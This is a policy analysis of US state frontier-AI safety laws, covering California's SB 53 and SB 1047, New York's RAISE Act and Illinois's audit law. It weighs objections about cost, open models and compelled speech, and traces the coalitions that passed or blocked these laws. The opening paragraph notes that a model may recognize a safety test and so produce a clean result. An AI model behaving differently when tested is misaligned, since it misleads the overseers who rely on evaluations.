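A test that catches dangerous behavior is informative, but a clean result may mean only that the model recognized the test. How much this matters depends on what a law does with the results. A law that lets a developer release a model because of a clean result relies on the weaker evidence. If the developer only has to publish its results, outsiders can decide how far to trust them, but only if they have details of the method, and SB 53 requires only summaries.

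The objection was strongest against the first version of SB 1047. ITIF, a technology think tank, complained in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that developers would have to predict a model's abilities before training it and certify the prediction under penalty of perjury. Legislators later dropped that certification.

*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) found that neither law requires specific tests. Developers can therefore replace a test once models have learned to recognize it, without waiting for legislators to amend the law. But the laws are also unclear about how much testing they require, and a developer could exploit that.

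The best reply to the objection is that waiting is also risky. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad rules, while delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. The report also acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

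The shortage of qualified evaluators matters mainly for stricter bills. If six developers were covered, Illinois would need six audits a year, and the Massachusetts proposal would need six audits plus at least 18 rounds of evaluation. The Illinois audits are also easier. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors there check whether developers follow their own published standards, so they do not have to determine how dangerous a model is.

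### Compliance costs and small firms

The US Commerce Department under President Biden proposed making developers of advanced models report to the government every quarter, and its estimates give a rough idea of how much work compliance might take. The department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours among all 15 and got 333 each. With only five companies, the figure would be 1,000.

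Industry groups called the official estimate far too low. Rinehart also asked AI models to play a compliance officer, and their highest estimate for the first year was 1,140 hours. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at up to $815,500 a year. The table prices the hours at two rates from Rinehart: $56.40 for a mix of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, and $148 for outside cybersecurity consultants.

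| Estimate | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $5 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 hours at $56.40 | $19,000 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 1,140 hours at $148 | $169,000 | 0.03% | 3.4% |
| Wan's upper figure | $815,500 | 0.16% | 16% |

Rinehart warns that such estimates are notoriously unreliable, and these leave out the cost of running tests or delaying a release. But even ten times Wan's figure would be only 1.6% of revenue for the smallest company with SB 53's full duties. The same costs could ruin a start-up, so it matters whom each bill covers. Here are four invented companies:

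| Company | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 text | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds an app on another company's model | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Spends $2 million modifying a very large open model | No duties | No duties | Unclear |
| Spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations; revenue of $20 million | Full duties | Full duties | Basic report on each model, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
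| Trains the same model; revenue of $5 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The third company earns little, but a firm that can spend $150 million on one model is not small in the usual sense. The second is a harder case because SB 53 counts the computing power used in both the original training and later modifications. A start-up that modifies a model already above the threshold may therefore need a lawyer to determine whether it has "trained" a frontier model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities also create loopholes for companies that want to avoid the rules.

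The complaint about small firms is much stronger against another California transparency bill, AB 412, which would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) welcomed the bill's delay because the bill threatened small developers. Legislators took it up again in 2026, and Mullin objected in Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that the required information often does not exist. A disclosure requirement is therefore a light burden only if the developer already has the information or can get it cheaply.

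### Conflicts between state laws

Lawyers disagree about whether the enacted frontier laws form a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that Illinois has added to "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "a de facto national compliance standard". Their texts are very similar:

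| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue for full duties | Above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
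| Statement of who owns the developer | None | Every two years | Every year |

The three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms and require safety frameworks to cover most of the same topics. A developer can obey all three by following the strictest rule on each point. For example, a report filed within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. The developer still has to deal with three sets of officials, and in New York it must help pay for the office that supervises it.

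California, New York and Illinois also prepared for a federal law. Their laws let a state agency recognize a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A developer that chooses to follow the recognized rule then meets the matching state duty. In California and New York, this covers only incident reports. Illinois extends it to frameworks and audits, but only if the federal standard requires equally rigorous audits.

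In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three states' laws into federal law and then override state rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The company evidently thought the duties were workable but did not want more states adding to them. That worry is reasonable because the Massachusetts proposal would require much more than Illinois does, and differences between states will probably grow if legislators move from disclosure to outside testing.

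Opponents also make this objection on constitutional grounds. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, a state may not burden trade between states too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills impose costs outside the state that far outweigh their local benefits. Courts have lately been reluctant to strike down laws on this ground. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

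### Open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor, update or switch off other people's copies. Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that SB 1047's shutdown requirement would undermine the community of researchers and companies that build on open models, according to Communications of the ACM. She also agreed with a federal agency's report that there was too little evidence of extra risk from open models to justify banning them.

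SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care over modified copies of their models. It did not ban open models, but this duty might have led a cautious company to stop publishing weights.

SB 53 avoids most of this problem. It imposes no shutdown duty or new liability for harm, and its rules on protecting weights cover unreleased weights. The 15 days for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it, so the developer of an open model does not have to monitor strangers' computers. Developers of open and closed models alike must assess the model and publish a summary before or at release.

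The case for testing before release is stronger for open models, because their developers cannot withdraw them later. Users can also remove the safeguards, so a useful test has to show what the model can do without them, and this kind of testing costs more.

### Compelled speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak, and this includes companies. Courts apply one of three standards to disclosure laws:

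- *Zauderer* (1985) is the most lenient. A state can make a business disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information unless the duty is unjustified or unduly burdensome.
- *Central Hudson* (1980) covers other commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny applies to most other compelled speech. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws pass.

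Elon Musk's xAI cited these precedents in its challenge to AB 2013, a 2024 California law that makes developers publish a high-level summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models, and applied the *Central Hudson* test. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later in the case but had not shown it was likely to win.

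xAI also argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. The judge accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but found the company's claims too general, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) recounts. This argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe what they have removed and keep the full text for five years.

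Legal experts quoted in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (Transformer) feared that xAI's appeal could endanger disclosure laws across the country. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28.

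A climate disclosure decision nine days before that hearing best indicates how the court might rule. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. But they found that the state probably could not make companies report their suppliers' emissions or publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change. The risk assessments called for predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject, so the court applied strict scrutiny. The ruling was preliminary, so the state can still defend these requirements at trial.

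By this reasoning, a duty to report a safety incident or a test result looks fairly safe from challenge, because it concerns facts about the developer's own product. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable because it involves predictions. California could answer that a developer's description of a product it sells is closer to ordinary commercial speech than a forecast of future climate laws is. It could also point out that SB 53 lets each developer set its own risk thresholds.

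The free-speech objection therefore threatens light duties more than some strict ones. A rule that makes a developer secure its model weights or run a test regulates conduct rather than speech. The judges in the climate case suggested that California could limit emissions directly. If courts struck down requirements to publish risk assessments, legislators who still wanted to act might have to choose more intrusive rules.

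### Bills too weak to defend

Some critics think disclosure laws do too little. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualified for protection. A developer can also publish an honest account of a poor safety plan and still comply with the law.

An audit does not solve this problem by itself. The American Enterprise Institute asked why an early draft of the RAISE Act made developers meet a "reasonableness" standard even if their models had passed an audit. The reason is that a compliance audit does not assess whether the developer's plan was good enough.

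Weak bills would have a political problem if they attracted no committed defenders. That description fits Virginia's HB 2094, whose veto the privacy group EPIC welcomed, but it fits the frontier bills poorly. SB 53 had dozens of listed supporters and passed the Assembly by a wider margin than SB 1047. In court, 28 scholars and civil society groups defended AB 2013, according to S.T.O.P. (2026), a privacy group that joined them. They called disclosure the "lightest touch" form of AI regulation and noted that xAI had already complied without apparent harm. But signing a letter or a legal brief takes little effort, so these numbers are weak evidence of how hard the groups would fight.

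### Which duties each objection affects

| Objection | Publishing frameworks and reporting incidents | Audits and outside evaluations | Release bans, shutdown duties and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are unreliable | Weak | Strong for evaluations, weaker for compliance audits | Strong |
| Small firms bear the cost | Weak with a high revenue threshold | Weak with a high revenue threshold | Stronger if modified models are covered |
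| State rules conflict | Weak so far | Moderate, and likely to grow | Strong if states set different limits |
| Open models suffer | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Disclosure compels speech | Serious for risk assessments, weak for incident reports | Moderate if developers must publish the findings | Weak |

Even some critics of AI regulation accept minimal requirements. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* calls for overriding the patchwork of state AI laws but would still require the few developers of the largest models to have public safety protocols, report incidents promptly and protect whistleblowers.

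Flaws in the text help explain why SB 1047 met so much resistance, but they don't reliably predict which bills pass. Utah's HB 286 failed even though it required no audit, while Illinois legislators passed a stricter law 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to the news site MeriTalk.

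## Coalitions that have succeeded

Supporters of AI regulation have succeeded both in blocking a measure and in passing one. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in May 2026 Illinois legislators passed an audit requirement for frontier developers with only five votes against. Members of a coalition only have to agree that a measure is bad to block it, but to pass a testing requirement they have to agree on who must test what and then get that text past every veto point.

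### The Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in 2024.

Putting the ban in a budget bill meant it needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes. But each provision in such a bill must have a real effect on the federal budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to $500 million in new funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. A state that took any of this money would have had to stop regulating AI or risk losing its share of the existing $42.5 billion broadband program as well.

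This condition put the most pressure on rural states, many of them Republican. Obsolete calculated that Montana's broadband money equaled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% in New York.

The ban's opponents had little else in common:

- State officials. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a group of 17 Republican governors. Forty state attorneys general also objected, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, and more than 260 state legislators signed a letter.
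- Unions, civil-rights groups and churches. The Markup, a news outlet, lists the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals.
- Parents. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* mentions a group whose children had died as a result of online harms.
- Republicans in Congress. Senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly asked their leader to remove the ban. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would vote against the whole budget bill if it came back to the House with the ban in it.

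The ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei broke with his peers and called it "far too blunt an instrument".

Two days before the vote, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics argued that this condition undid most of the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, citing "problems with the language", and sponsored the amendment that removed the ban.

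Senators opposed the ban less strongly than the tally suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could defeat it by joining all 47 Democrats. Once Blackburn had left the deal, its supporters had little reason to vote for a ban that was going to fail, and PBS reported that even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the coalition against the ban won only because one senator withdrew from the deal.

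The budget bill's narrow margin also helped. The Senate passed the bill 51–50 later that day, with the vice president breaking the tie, MeriTalk reported. Republican leaders could not risk losing many votes over a provision that was not central to the bill.

The allies never had to decide what AI law should contain or take a position on audits. Blackburn wanted to protect children and performers, while Sanders and Greene defended states' powers. In Tsebelis's terms, they were defending the status quo, so they needed to win at only one veto point. The vote created no testing duty, but it left states free to create one. Later that month, Scott Wiener added the main duties on developers to California's SB 53.

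### The defense bill of December 2025

House Republican leaders looked for another way to override state laws that autumn and considered adding preemption to the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Members of both parties objected, and on December 2 Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill would not include preemption.

Congress held no recorded vote on preemption this time. Leaders had to choose between including it and passing the defense bill smoothly, and they left it out. Nine days later, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. A coalition that blocks a measure in Congress may therefore have to block it again, and its opponents may turn to the executive branch, where the coalition has no vote.

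### How Illinois passed an audit requirement

Illinois's law began as a fight between two developers. In April 2026 Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, described their rival bills:

- SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected a frontier developer from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. The developer would have needed a public safety plan, and would have lost the protection if it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.
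- SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, would have required public plans for safety and child protection. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

Anthropic called the first bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". A month later, both companies were supporting a third bill, SB 315, which had neither the liability shield nor the new liability for harm to children.

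Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, had introduced a frontier safety bill in February, but by mid-April it had not left committee. On May 11 she put new text into SB 315, an unrelated bill from 2025 that made technical changes to a law on predatory loans. Illinois's constitution requires each chamber to read a bill on three different days, and the old bill had already had two of its Senate readings. Her allies then moved quickly, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records:

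| Date in 2026 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Senate committee, first amendment | 13–0 |
| May 20 | Senate committee, second amendment | 13–0 |
| May 21 | Senate | 52–5 |
| May 26 | House committee | 12–0 |
| May 27 | House | 110–0 |
| July 6 | Governor JB Pritzker signs | – |

Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, led the bill in the House. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so they could have passed it alone, but at least 12 Republican senators voted for it.

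#### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps most of the duties in California's and New York's laws, such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. Large developers must also send summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally to the state's emergency agency, normally every three months.

The yearly audit is the main addition. Auditors must have worked with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but it can restrict copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any serious departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days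 to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Failing to get an audit can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can sue. Whistleblower protection starts in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later.

#### The dispute over auditors

Trade associations mostly objected to the audit. According to the law firm Akerman, the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that Illinois had no standards or qualified evaluators for it, and wanted the state to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut were doing. On the morning of the vote, Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked House members to oppose the bill. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to TechNet in 2025,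 so it was probably opposing a bill that two of its members supported.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, told senators that audits would be expensive for start-ups with few or no lawyers. This argument was weak because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit. His stronger argument was that the audit broke with the idea of three states following the same rules.

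John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, made the most useful criticism when he told the committee on May 13 that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Edly-Allen's amendments then set out who could be an auditor and what an audit had to cover, and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. CNHI, a newspaper company, reported that Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI had asked for changes. Curran signed on as a co-sponsor on May 27, and so did the Republican leader in the House, Tony McCombie.

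Didech told Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights added that the law would encourage more firms to offer them. That is plausible, because few firms will invest in a service that nobody has to buy. But the market has only until 2028 to develop, and there is no standard for such audits yet.

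#### What supporters did differently

California's legislators had removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53 eight months earlier, even though it would not have started until 2030. Illinois's supporters had three advantages that Wiener lacked.

The bill's supporters had two laws to copy. Because California was already enforcing the basic duties, legislators could not easily call them untested or extreme, and the debate narrowed to the one new duty. Didech also presented the bill as a substitute for federal action, saying that "the states shouldn't be doing this".

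OpenAI had also changed its position. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by 2026 it wanted states to pass matching laws that Congress could later adopt, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists independent audits among the elements that states should share, but also warns against "policy creep". OpenAI backed an audit in Illinois of whether developers follow their own frameworks, but opposed outside evaluations of the models themselves in Massachusetts.

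Illinois Governor Pritzker also supported the bill, saying on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing it, whereas Newsom had criticized SB 1047 only after it passed. The Trump administration had warned states to wait for a national framework, according to Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard*. The warning had little influence on Pritzker, a Democrat who often quarreled with Trump in public.

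The speed of the process probably helped too. Opponents had 16 days between the new text and the final vote, compared with almost seven months for SB 1047. But a fast process also gives legislators and the public less time to find mistakes, although in this case the senators did find the gap in the rules on auditors.

Some supporters think the law is still too modest. Scott Wisor of Secure AI said the next step should be outside evaluation of the risks themselves (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

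### Why popular bills still fail

Polls on AI testing usually find large majorities in favor, but the numbers depend on the question. In a 2024 David Binder Research poll, 77% of Californians surveyed supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization co-sponsored SB 1047, commissioned the poll.

Two polls on SB 1047 itself gave opposite results that August. The AI Policy Institute found 65% support. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favor and 46% against, after telling people that the bill would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, and could expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. That description was slanted, since SB 1047 would have spared nearly all start-ups. Still, such a large gap suggests that many people had no firm opinion and were reacting to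 the summary they were given.

Gallup asked a fairer question in 2025 because it included a tradeoff. It found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But legislators can't tell from support for "rules" in general whether voters want a published framework, a yearly audit or a power to block releases.

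Politicians also care about how many people will change their vote over an issue. Suppose 80% of voters support a testing bill and 20% oppose it, but only 2% of each group would switch candidates because of it. A legislator who votes for the bill gains 1.6 points and loses 0.4, a net gain of 1.2 points. If the bill's opponents then pay for advertisements on crime or taxes that reduce the legislator's support by 2 points, the legislator ends up with a net loss of 0.8 points. If 6% of each group would switch, the net gain from the vote would be 3.6 points, and the legislator would still be 1.6 points ahead after the same advertisements.

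Public attention to AI surged in autumn 2026 after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and AI became an issue in the midterm elections. But voters may not have been thinking about testing. Much of the anger in the campaigns was about data centers, and someone who votes against a data center may have no view on who should evaluate frontier models.

The effect on legislation was also uneven. British ministers proposed a new power over AI incidents in October, while the Senate's talks stalled. Illinois had passed its law months before the surge, with no sign that voters were demanding it.

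### Six possible ingredients of success

Advocates often suggest that a testing bill will pass if it has the right feature, such as a Republican sponsor or protections for children. The table compares six such features across state and federal bills. It counts only lead sponsors, and for New York it uses the law as amended.

| Feature | Became law with it | Became law without it | Failed or still pending with it |
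|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety in the same bill | None | California, New York, Illinois | Utah HB 286, Tennessee, Nebraska |
| Republican lead sponsor | None | California, New York, Illinois | Utah HB 286, Tennessee, Nebraska, FRONTIER Act |
| Support from a major developer | California, Illinois | Unclear for New York | SB 1047, Massachusetts, FRONTIER Act |
| Text based on an existing law | New York, Illinois | California | Utah HB 286, Tennessee, Nebraska |
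| Attached to a larger bill | None | California, New York, Illinois | Massachusetts |
| Recent incident or alarm | Illinois | California, New York | Warner's AI Safety Board bill |

New York's entry for developer support is unclear because OpenAI told Munis it had worked with legislators there but did not say when or on which provisions.

None of the six guarantees success. Child safety helped defeat the moratorium because it gave Republicans such as Blackburn a reason to oppose their party's leaders. It is less useful for passing a testing bill, because opponents can accept the protections for children and reject the rest. Legislators in Tennessee and Nebraska tried that when they narrowed their bills to chatbots, and both bills still stalled or failed.

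Bills with Republican sponsors did worse in the table, mostly because Republicans lead such bills mainly in Republican states, where the White House has the most influence. Recruiting Republican co-sponsors, as Edly-Allen did, may make a law harder to repeal if control of the legislature changes.

Support from a developer has the best record of the six. It divides the industry and makes it harder for opponents to argue that nobody can comply. But Anthropic supported SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Developers' support also depends partly on a bill's content, because companies are more willing to endorse duties they already meet. A sponsor who weakens a bill to win a developer's endorsement may therefore give up the bill's purpose.

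Copying an existing law saves drafting time and answers the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. But it did not help Utah's HB 286, which the White House opposed because of what the bill copied. Attaching a measure to a larger bill has disappointed both sides. Supporters of preemption tried it twice and failed, and Beeban Kidron, who tried it in the British Parliament, won only reports from the government.

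At the signing of the Illinois bill, Didech cited recent events to argue for it: a mass shooting inspired by AI, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public. Warner could cite more alarming events in September, but a single objection from Cruz stopped Warner's bill.

The table's ten bills are too few to separate the effects of these six features, which a bill can have or lack in 64 combinations. All three successful bills also came from states where Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, a factor not among the six. Democratic control was not enough to enact SB 1047 or Connecticut's earlier bills, to which the governors objected.

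Connecticut may soon offer a better test. Its legislators left stricter safety requirements for developers out of their own law in spring 2026, but that July the Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) urged the next legislature to follow California, New York and Illinois in adopting them. A vote in 2027 would show whether a third state's example, and the developers' endorsement of it, had changed legislators' minds.
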